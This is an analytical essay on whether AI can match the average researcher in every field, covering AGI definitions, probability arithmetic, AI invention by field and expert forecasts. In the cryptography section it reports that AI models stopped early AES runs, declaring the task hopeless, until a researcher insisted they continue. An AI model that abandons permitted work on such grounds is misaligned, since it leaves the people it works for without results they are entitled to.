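*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, several kinds of memory, and visual and auditory processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. The test excludes physical skills and specialist know-how, so a machine could score 100 per cent and lack the chemistry expertise to replace a petroleum researcher. A machine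 could also match researchers in every field and score below 100 per cent, because the test includes keeping a musical beat and reacting quickly to a signal.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions of this type also leave open whether a system may wait for instructions. This matters in phase IV, where AGI might have to choose the problem itself.

| Definition | Tasks that count | Human yardstick | Physical work? | Cost limit | One system? | Compared with the every-field condition |
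|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott's AGI | Any intellectual task | Average researcher in each field | No | None | Yes, with tools | The condition itself |
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Yes | Below human cost | No | Stricter, except that many machines may share the work |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes | Below human cost | No | Stricter, with the same exception |
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | 90th percentile | No | Five times human cost | Yes | Stricter on skill and cost, looser on coverage |
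| Competent AGI | Most cognitive tasks | Median skilled adult | No | None | Yes | Looser |
| AGI in Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult | No | None | Yes | Looser on expertise, stricter on some mental abilities |

The first row uses the weaker reading of Abbott's definition. The strict reading includes tasks that only the best inventors can do, so it would require more skill than any other definition in the table.

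### No person works in every field

Hendrycks and colleagues say their standard is an individual, not "a superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know. But matching the skilled person in every field does require an aggregate. A machine that matched one average researcher would be competent in one field, perhaps two, while covering every field would mean combining the expertise of thousands of specialists. Abbott therefore needs a further argument to get from "intelligence comparable to a person" to "every field."

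A machine could match the skilled person in every field by learning each one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human-level generality is a poor goal because human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised abilities, and that a better measure is how quickly a system acquires new skills. Many people capable of becoming an average chemist could have become an average electrical engineer with different training. If a machine could learn as flexibly, a company could copy it and train each copy for a different field. This would require the ability to learn any technical field and enough training material in each.

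AI might not match the skilled person in every field, for two reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, so in 2025 a leading model could not build up experience on the job as a new employee does. And in fields where researchers pass on much of their know-how by working together in the lab, the written record may not be enough to train a machine.

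### The last field sets the date

A machine satisfies the condition only when it has matched researchers in the slowest field. If *T*₁ is the date for the first field on a list, *T*₂ the date for the second, and so on up to *n* fields, then

*T*(every field) = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ).

Suppose there are 20 fields, and that by some year a machine has a 90 per cent chance of matching the average researcher in each. If the fields are independent, success in one gives no information about the others, and the chance of success in all 20 is

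0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 per cent. If the fields move together perfectly, the machine succeeds in all of them or none, and the chance is 90 per cent. The expected number of successes is 18 in both cases, so a forecaster who knew only the average rate of progress could not tell which case applied.

For an even chance of success in all 20 independent fields, the chance in each would have to be about 97 per cent. A definition that requires only "most" fields is far less sensitive to the chance in each field. If the fields are independent and the chance in each is the original 90 per cent, the chance of success in at least 18 of the 20 is about 68 per cent, and success in more than half is almost certain.

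The number 20 is arbitrary. With 100 independent fields, the chance of success in all of them would be about 1 in 38,000. Abbott wants patent offices to define fields narrowly, which would make the list much longer. But narrower fields are less likely to be independent, since a machine that has mastered one class of catalysts has probably learned most of what it needs for another.

When people think about AGI in general, they may overlook the fields that would be automated last. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet the average forecasts put it about 70 years later, a result that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) calls surprising. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had considered four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher,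 and had named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult occupations may have made automating every occupation seem harder.

### Whether fields advance together

Abbott's AGI enters every field at once, which assumes that AI's abilities in different fields improve together. There are good reasons to think they are strongly connected. Developers train one general model and sell it to customers in all fields, and reading papers, doing mathematics and writing programs are useful in most of them. Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), both cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, found that the abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. A shared weakness can also limit AI in many fields. A model that cannot remember what happened last month will struggle with any long research project, and solving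 that problem would help chemists and engineers alike.

Evidence from work outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used thousands of evaluations by workers and found that AI was improving broadly across tasks and occupations. The tasks were text-based, however, so the result may not extend to fields in which researchers learn mainly from physical experiments.

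One argument for treating success in each field as independent is that fields differ in their data and feedback. A program can test thousands of versions of an algorithm in an hour, whereas a corrosion test may take months, and companies keep many of their results secret. Training can also force a choice between abilities. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as a fixed budget and proves that improving one ability can come at the expense of another unless the two share enough structure. If such trade-offs were severe, progress in one field would make failure elsewhere more likely, and the chance of success in all 20 fields could fall below 12 per cent.

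A mixture of the two assumptions is more plausible than either alone. Suppose general AI progress has a 90 per cent chance of going well. If it does, each field has a 98 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. If progress stalls, each has an 18 per cent chance. The chance for any one field is still 90 per cent, but the chance for all 20 is about 60 per cent.

This calculation still treats the fields as equally difficult. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) suggests that some abilities stay behind even as systems improve. The AI systems in that study differed in overall ability but had similar strengths and weaknesses. Factual memory and language were among their strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of objects were among the weakest. If one field depends heavily on a persistent weakness, it limits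 the chance of success in all of them, even when the average is high. With a 90 per cent chance of success in each of 19 fields and a 50 per cent chance in mechanical design, the chance of success in all 20 cannot exceed 50 per cent, however strongly success in one field is correlated with success in the others.

### Brilliant at chemistry, poor at mechanisms

A system that designs catalysts better than any chemist but cannot design a reliable gearbox could count as a competent AGI if it did well enough on most other tasks. It would still fail the every-field condition. A high average score can hide such a failure, since a system that scores 100 per cent in nine fields and zero in the tenth averages 90 per cent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore treats general intelligence as adequate performance in every domain, on the ground that a severe weakness in one usually impairs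 the whole.

In technology, how much a weakness in one field matters depends on how much that field overlaps with others. The system could replace chemists who work on catalysts while mechanical engineers kept their jobs, so different fields would be in different phases of Abbott's scheme. But many products draw on several fields. An asthma inhaler needs both a drug formulation and a valve that delivers the right dose, so a system that was weak at designing mechanisms would also be limited in what it could invent in medicine.

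Strong abilities can sometimes make up for weak ones. A system that is bad at picturing moving parts might write a simulation and test thousands of gearboxes in it, which would work as long as the simulation was accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such workarounds can give a "brittle illusion of general capability". An inventor's employer cares more about the results than the method, but the workaround has to succeed as often as the average engineer does.

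Because AI's abilities are uneven, a machine that had just reached the average researcher's level in the field where AI progresses most slowly would probably be far above that level in the others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, expects the first one to be superhuman at many of them. Abbott's phase IV sometimes seems to imply that a person would only have to beat an average machine, which might be true in just a few slow fields.

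### A general system that calls narrow ones

Abbott expects a general system to use narrow AI wherever narrow AI stays ahead. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go player in 2017. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also favour testing the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, and point out that the human brain has specialised parts too.

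The human researcher must have the same tools as the AI system. Burnell and colleagues recommend this for their comparisons, since a system with the equivalent of a calculator can otherwise seem more intelligent merely because of that tool. If chemists already use a program that predicts protein structures, a general system has to match chemists who have the program, which is harder than matching chemists without it.

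Tools also don't help in the slowest fields if no good narrow program exists for them. The general system could try to write one, but this would be harder for designing hip implants than it was for Go, where fixed rules and a clear winner gave AlphaGo's developers a quick and certain test of success. The general system also has to know which program to use and when to distrust the answer, so it still needs some general competence in the field.

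### A design but no prototype

A system that can design a new alloy but cannot melt metal satisfies the every-field condition, which covers only intellectual work. It would fail the HLMI and FAOL tests. Patent law makes a similar distinction, since conception does not require the inventor to build anything. In an early example from Abbott's history of the Eurisko program, Eurisko produced a chip design and James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, built the chip.

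The division is less clear in fields where researchers find out what works by trying it. There, the system needs people or robots to run experiments and report the results before it can improve its design. Morris and colleagues do not include physical experience in their definition, but they allow that some cognitive tasks may require it. If so, a machine without a body might be unable to match metallurgists even at design, and it could need physical experience to meet a standard that excludes physical work.

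### A machine that costs more than a researcher

A machine that matches the average researcher at three times the price satisfies the every-field condition and LEAP's cost limit, but not HLMI or FAOL. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, LEAP's limit allows running costs of up to $1 million for the same work. Some companies would pay that to finish sooner or because they could not hire enough people, while others would keep their researchers.

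The price also affects the law, because the inventive machine standard depends on normal research practice. If a machine matched researchers in every field but was too expensive for most of them to use routinely, the skilled person would remain human.

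## Which parts of inventing AI already does, field by field

Abbott's argument depends on the premise that inventing consists of intellectual tasks, so an AI that can do those tasks can invent. Inventing usually involves five steps: finding a problem worth solving, conceiving a solution, predicting whether it will work, building and testing it, and recognising its worth. A chemist might learn that beetles have become resistant to existing pesticides, think of a new compound, and estimate from its structure whether it will kill beetles and spare bees. The chemist then makes the compound, sprays it on a test plot, and perhaps notices that it also kills a fungus.

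Patent law treats conception as the inventor's work, but the other mental steps can contribute to it. In his comments to the USPTO, Abbott wrote that a person might count as the inventor of something a machine produced if they identified the problem, selected the data or recognised what was inventive in the output. A person may deserve credit for picking one good design out of thousands, but not for reading an answer that is obviously good.

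### Abbott's early cases

Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko around 1980. He gave the program some knowledge of basic microchips, simple rules for altering them and criteria for judging the results. Eurisko combined existing structures or changed them at random, then kept the interesting ones. It could also discover new rules of thumb and use them to modify its own code. The program conceived the designs and roughly predicted their value, while Lenat chose the problem and the criteria and a Stanford professor built the chip. Lenat told Abbott in 2018 that he thought Eurisko had created several patentable inventions. No patent office ruled on that, because Stanford abandoned its application.

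Stephen Thaler, who later created DABUS, built the Creativity Machine, which Abbott credits with an invention patented in 1998. The machine randomly disturbed one neural network so that it produced variations on what it had learned, and used another network to pick out the promising ones. The patent examiner found the invention new and not obvious but had no reason to investigate how much the machine contributed, so the patent isn't evidence of that. The account of the machine's role comes from Thaler.

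NASA's antenna is better documented. Engineers specified how the antenna had to send and receive signals, and an evolutionary program generated bent-wire shapes, simulated each one and bred new shapes from the best. People still chose the mission and built the antenna. Gregory Hornby and colleagues, the NASA researchers whose 2006 paper Abbott cites, compared the result with an antenna that a contractor had designed in the usual way for the same mission. The evolved design took about three person-months, against five for the conventional one. A pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of conventional ones. The program did well because a simulator could score each shape quickly and accurately.

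Abbott expected more of IBM's Watson, which he said was already identifying new drug targets and new uses for existing drugs. Watson searched published research for connections that people had missed. In 2016, researchers at the Barrow Neurological Institute in Arizona used it to rank about 1,500 genes by how likely they were to be linked to the nerve disease ALS. When they examined the top ten in the laboratory, they linked eight to the disease, five of them for the first time.

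IBM nevertheless stopped selling Watson for Drug Discovery in April 2019 because of weak sales, several months before Abbott sent his article to the USPTO. In 2022 it sold much of the data and software of its Watson health business to a private equity firm. The ALS result was a success, and weak sales do not show that Watson's suggestions were bad. But Watson did not become the usual way to find new uses for drugs, a role Abbott had thought machines might soon fill.

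### Algorithms and software

The strongest evidence for Abbott's premise comes from algorithms, because a computer can test an algorithm as well as propose one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses much the same cycle as Eurisko, but a large language model makes the changes. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, the system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the problem. The language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the new versions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the population, and the ranking preserves some variety so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

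AlphaEvolve does the conceiving and most of the testing, but a person has to describe the problem, supply a starting program and usually write the evaluator, which can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians and scientists use the system, found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only by seeing what the system did with their first attempt. In 2018, Ouellette objected to Abbott's proposal on the grounds that defining the problem is the hard part of many inventions, and these users' experience supports her.

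The results have reached working products. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, credits it with cutting one kind of unnecessary writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20 per cent. The system also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to plan routes 10.4 per cent more efficiently than its already heavily optimised method, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. The developer chose these successes and gives no count of failed attempts, but they are improvements of the kind that companies pay software engineers to make.

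More recent systems divide the work among teams of AI agents. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes agent teams that improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. The largest gain was a factor of 290, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026). The agents also proved their algorithms correct in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This spares human experts much of the checking, although it cannot show that anyone needs the algorithm.

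OpenAI's results that autumn were more surprising. The discrete Fourier transform separates a signal into its frequencies, and MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones all use it. Since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform, has needed about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs slightly fewer, which made it faster only in a very theoretical sense, as Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, pointed out. On 24 November the company published a much stronger result. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that it settles the number of operations almost exactly:

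*c* · *N* (log *N*)^½ ≤ operations needed ≤ *C* · *N* (log *N*)^(½ + ε)

Here *c* is a fixed constant, ε can be any positive number, however small, and *C* may depend on ε. The new algorithm starts from a simpler transform that only adds and subtracts. It processes many inputs together so that a fairly simple polynomial gives the correct value for almost every output, then corrects the rest. The proof that no method can do much better is at least as important, because theorists had been trying to prove such limits since the 1970s. The proofs for both the algorithm and the limit have been checked by computer.

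The practical benefit is small. Maier estimates that the new method could be at most four or five times faster, even with a million samples. He adds that the theoretical model counts only arithmetic operations, whereas real programs spend much of their time moving data. He expects MRI scanners and audio software to keep using the old method.

Several other discoveries from the same period have this limitation. OpenAI's model found a way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers) in roughly *n*^2.25 steps, while the method taught in schools takes about *n*³. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported in November that OpenAI had also proved this exponent to be the lowest possible, which answers a question from the late 1960s. But most of the year's new algorithms are "galactic", according to Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, meaning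 that they outperform existing methods only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever use.

The new algorithm for multiplying whole numbers is an extreme case. David Harvey, a mathematician at UNSW Sydney who helped set the previous record, discussed it in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). The algorithm takes about *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) steps for numbers with *n* binary digits, and in the first version ε was 2⁻¹⁸². Even if *n* were 2¹⁰⁰, the saving would show up only in the 55th decimal place. Harvey still considers the algorithm an enormous advance, because most experts believed that no method could beat *n* log *n*.

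According to Harvey's note, the model found the improvement, but the algorithm builds directly on one that he and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021, and people had long considered the problem important. After two weeks of hard work, with another AI system explaining the paper to him, Harvey understood only a small part of it. He concluded that an automated system can now do one part of mathematical research, solving hard problems, "far better than any human".

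The volume of work is as unusual as its quality. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) counted 73 papers on theoretical computer science among the manuscripts that OpenAI's unreleased model had produced by 7 October. The computing can also be cheap. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions to ten mathematical problems with its Astra model earlier in the year cost about $2,000 in total, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

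These discoveries show that AI can conceive solutions that the best specialists had missed. They are weaker evidence that AI can invent in Abbott's sense, because a patentable invention must be useful and US law does not allow patents on abstract mathematics. AlphaEvolve's modest improvements to databases and delivery routes are closer to the work of most industrial researchers.

### Cryptography

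A digital signature proves that a message or document comes from its apparent sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that would stay secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found with one researcher in about 60 hours, at a computing cost of roughly $100,000.

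HAWK hides a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with very many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make the scheme easier to break, but nobody knew whether such a symmetry could be found until Claude found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's released program recovers a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

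The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of Claude read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. The copies also wrote the program that proved the attack worked. Claude did nearly all of the conceiving, predicting and testing, while people chose the target.

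HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition, but they describe the discovery as a smaller advance than these figures suggest. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the cryptographer Leo Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, believes only a modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Ducas considers taking the last step easier than finding the right direction, which people had already done. The result still matters for Abbott's forecast, because the average researcher also spends most of their time taking the next step in a direction that others have found.

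Anthropic's other main result concerns AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The previous best attack on seven rounds tried 256 possible values at one stage and looked each one up in a huge table. Claude devised a mathematical fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. Even with the extra calculation this requires, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster. It is still impractical because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog on applied cryptography, judged the two results to be very different in quality.

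It is unusually clear who did what in the AES work, because Anthropic published the researcher's instructions. The models stopped the first runs early, saying that AES was too well studied for there to be anything left to find. The researcher replied that they were not trying because they thought the task impossible. A researcher then suggested seven rounds as the target. Over the next three days the system received only three substantive messages. All three urged it to look for something difficult and worth publishing, and one also told it not to switch to a different cipher. It found the fingerprint at the end of that period and spent several more days refining the attack. Nobody gave it a technical idea, but it would have abandoned the problem if a person had not insisted that it was worth solving.

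People also had to decide whether the answer was right. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in an attack that the model had found in a week, and the company's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it and write the paper. They were not specialists, so experts might have been faster. The attack on HAWK was much easier to check because it can be run from beginning to end. So was a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. Published methods needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while Claude's needs fewer than 2³⁰ and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Anyone can test the attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it.

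### Drugs

In medicine, a new compound is only the start of developing a drug. The most advanced test of an AI-designed drug is a trial of rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine is developing for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Its chemists and biologists then made candidates and tested them in the laboratory and in animals.

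In 2025 Insilico's researchers and their collaborators published a trial of 71 patients, divided into four groups, in *Nature Medicine*. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so chance could account for much of that difference. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had given the drug to the first patient in a phase III trial, the large study that regulators normally require before approving a drug.

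Insilico calls this the first phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI. The word "generative" matters because zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from a collaboration involving the software company Schrödinger, reached phase III in 2023. Its designers relied heavily on simulations of how molecules bind to one another, and chemists chose what to make. Whether that counts as AI design depends on the definition. For both drugs, people ran the experiments and doctors ran the trials.

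AI can also propose what to investigate. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that suggest, criticise and rank hypotheses. The system proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In two days it gave the explanation that they had spent years establishing and had not yet published. But the researchers had chosen the question, and one of their earlier papers already contained part of the reasoning.

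A system built by James Zou's group at Stanford comes closer to finding a problem independently. It reads a published paper and searches the accompanying biological data for anything the researchers missed. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* reported in October 2025 that the system, given data from people with COVID-19, found that certain immune cells were more likely to swell as they died, an idea the researchers had not explored. People still chose the paper and the data, and the finding is a lead for further research, a long way from a treatment.

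AI has changed clinical trials less than any other step in drug development. A model can propose a thousand molecules in a day, but it can't shorten a 12-week study of patients. When each set of results takes months, an AI system may get only a few chances to correct its predictions.

### Chemistry and materials

Chemists have gone further in automating experiments. Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist, in which a language model plans chemical reactions and carries them out with robotic equipment. Its first demonstrations used well-known reactions, so they showed that AI can perform an experiment but not that it can invent a compound. An unreleased version can also do computational chemistry. Gomes told Scientific American that a student had complained that it took half an hour to work out an intermediate stage of a reaction, a problem that had taken Gomes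 more than a year as a graduate student.

In a "self-driving" laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one without waiting for a person. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. The team took its targets from computer predictions of stable materials, and the lab's software worked out recipes from the scientific literature and adjusted them when they failed.

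Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues then re-examined the published measurements and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. A-Lab identified its products by automatically matching each powder's X-ray scattering pattern, and the critics found many of the matches poor. They also argued that some supposedly new compounds were already known. A predicted crystal might have two metals in separate, regularly arranged positions, but in the real powder the metals were probably mixed at random, as in compounds chemists had made before.

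A-Lab's robots did mix and heat the powders, and its team defended the work as a demonstration of automated synthesis, but the lab was weak at identifying what it had made. An average materials chemist might have caught the problem from the measurements, so a laboratory that runs 24 hours a day could still be a poor substitute for that chemist. This was in 2023, and a later model might interpret the same data better.

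AI has also improved the tools chemists use. Google DeepMind reports that Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its machine-learned models of the forces between atoms about four times faster to train and run. Schrödinger expects this to let companies screen candidate molecules in days instead of months. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*, published in November 2026, reports that teams of agents have worked on open problems in fields including chemistry, always in collaboration with human experts.

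### Chips

AI has helped design chips that a company intends to manufacture. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for designing the company's TPUs, which are chips for running AI. It once proposed a circuit that Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called counterintuitive yet efficient, and engineers put it into the next generation of the chip.

Eurisko had also proposed a circuit that someone then built, but AlphaEvolve's circuit had to be good enough for a commercial product, in a field where a mistake is very expensive to correct after manufacture. Chip design suits AI because software can check whether a circuit computes the right answer and estimate its size, speed and power use before anyone makes it. People decided the chip's purpose and overall design, and AlphaEvolve contributed a component. Google has not published enough detail to show how much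 of the TPU AlphaEvolve designed.

AI also helps with manufacturing. Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, a process called lithography, which they first simulate on computers. The company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations several times faster, which lets it run much larger ones. Its engineers decide what to do with the results.

### Mechanical and electrical engineering

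There is little published evidence that AI can do the inventor's work in mechanical engineering. One of the clearer cases is at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where the engineer Ryan McClelland uses commercial AI software to design brackets and supports for scientific instruments. He specifies where the part must attach to other parts, what forces it must withstand and which regions it must stay out of. The software produces a shape, which often looks more like bone than machinery. In 2023 NASA said these parts could weigh up to two-thirds less than conventional ones, and a finished prototype could be ready in as little as a week.

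McClelland's software does the conceiving and some of the predicting, but only for the shape of a part whose job an engineer has already defined. NASA noted that a person has to check the result because the program sometimes makes a structure too thin. Inventing a new mechanism, such as a gearbox that works on a different principle, would also require deciding which parts to include and how they should move.

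Language models could in principle make those decisions, but reasoning about space and movement has been among their weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. Mechanical design often requires both. Models have improved rapidly since then, especially at long tasks, but their progress in software and mathematics does not show how much they have improved at reasoning about moving parts.

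Electrical engineering offers more cases, mostly in control and optimisation. NASA's antenna is still one of the best examples of a complete device. More recently, Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to the problem of deciding how much power each plant on a grid should generate to keep costs low without overloading any line. Only 14 per cent of the answers from the company's trained neural network satisfied the grid's physical limits. After AlphaEvolve's changes, more than 88 per cent did, which reduces the need for a slower program to correct them. The improvement was to software and required no new electrical equipment.

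### Comparisons with human engineers

The case reports show what AI can do at its best, but whether it can replace the average researcher also depends on how well that researcher performs. A proper test would give people and AI the same design task, tools and time, with judges who did not know which designs came from AI. Few published comparisons come close to this.

Researchers have argued for years over one of the best-known attempts to use AI in chip design. In 2021 a Google team reported in *Nature* that its AI could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and that the layouts equalled or surpassed those of human engineers, who needed months. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested their own reconstruction of the method and found that older optimisation techniques and commercial software generally produced better layouts. Google's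 researchers replied that the reconstruction had skipped the stage in which the AI learns from earlier chips, and had used much less computing power. Google still uses the method, now called AlphaChip, on its own chips, which suggests that it is valuable there but does not show whether it would beat a good engineer with the best commercial tools.

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months of concentrated effort. For Google's Willow quantum processor, it suggested circuits with a tenth of the error of designs that engineers had optimised by conventional means. In both cases, AlphaEvolve's users could benefit from what people had learned by working on the problem first. The comparisons also leave out the time that experts spent preparing the evaluator.

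In the same week as the AI's attack on HAWK, a person obtained similar results but did not get the credit for being first. So on that problem, the best human cryptographers were still close to the AI in July 2026. The average cryptographer, the relevant competitor in Abbott's forecast, had not found the attack in two years of public review.

### From single tasks to whole projects

An AI that can do each step of inventing may still fail to complete an invention, because an error at one step can ruin the rest. Doug Downey and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested 57 AI agents on scientific work, in a study that Scientific American described in October 2025. The agents completed about 70 per cent of specific research tasks. But they succeeded only 1 per cent of the time when they had to generate an idea, plan and run an experiment, analyse the data and write a full report.

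These two figures are consistent with each other. If a project consists of *k* tasks, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all of them is 0.7^*k*, which falls to about 1 per cent when *k* is 13. The same arithmetic implies that whole projects can improve suddenly. If the success rate for each task rose to 95 per cent, the chance of completing all 13 would be

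0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51,

or about 51 per cent. Real tasks are not independent, and an agent that can notice and correct its own mistakes will do better than this formula predicts.

The study is more than a year old, and the 1 per cent figure is out of date for work done entirely on a computer. In the AES project, Claude searched the literature, proposed ideas, tested them and developed the successful one into a complete attack, with only a few nontechnical messages from a person. No comparable case exists in the fields above that depend on physical experiments. An agent developing an alloy cannot retry a failed step thousands of times in an afternoon, so it needs a higher success rate at each step.

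AI has changed the choice of problem less than the other mental steps. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, expects AI eventually to ask its own questions and to design and perform its own experiments. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that systems without experience of the physical world will ask new questions about it. Both spoke to Scientific American in 2025, before the results in mathematics and cryptography. Those results do not settle the disagreement, because people had picked almost all of the problems, often decades earlier.

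This matters less for the average researcher than for an independent inventor. Employers usually tell industrial researchers what to work on, and they could give an AI the same instructions. Researchers do choose many smaller problems themselves, such as which of several failures to investigate, but AI agents already make such choices in software and mathematics.

### The five steps in each field

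Abbott's premise is well supported in algorithms and cryptography, where AI can conceive a solution and test it on a computer. It is only partly supported in drugs, chemistry and chips, and has hardly been tested in mechanical engineering. In the table, "AI alone" means people set the goal but supplied nothing essential to that step. Each entry describes the best published cases up to early December 2026, which are well ahead of ordinary practice.

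| Field | Finding the problem | Conceiving a solution | Predicting whether it works | Building and testing | Recognising its worth | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and software | People | AI alone | AI alone | AI alone | AI with people | Strong, though many of the new algorithms have no practical use |
| Cryptography | People | AI alone | AI alone | AI alone if the attack can run in full, otherwise with people | AI with people | Strong, but mostly from one company |
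| Drugs | AI with people | AI with people | AI with people | People | People | Moderate, with the main phase III trial just beginning |
| Chemistry and materials | People | AI with people | AI with people | AI alone for some routine experiments, otherwise with people | People | Mixed, with disputed claims of new materials |
| Chips | People | AI with people | AI with people | People, using automated checks | People | Moderate, but mostly from Google |
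| Electrical engineering | People | AI with people | AI with people | People | People | Thin for complete devices, better for control software |
| Mechanical engineering | People | AI with people, for the shapes of single parts | AI with people | People | People | Thin |

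## What surveys of experts say about the date

Abbott based his estimate of "perhaps twenty-five years", or about 2044, on two polls of AI experts, one from a conference on AGI and a larger one from 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the larger poll in full. Later surveys have produced dates from 2047 to 2164, and the answers have depended more on the wording of the question than on the year of the survey.

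### Where the twenty-five years came from

Müller and Bostrom, then philosophers at the University of Oxford, sent a short online questionnaire to four groups. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31 per cent) replied.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
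| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The 2012 questionnaire avoided the term "AGI", which might have put some people off. It described a machine able to work in most professions "at least as well as a typical human", and called this high-level machine intelligence. AI researchers later used the same name for a much stricter standard, which required a machine to match humans at every task, so the predicted dates are not directly comparable. A machine could meet the 2012 standard and still be bad at research, since most professions do not involve any.

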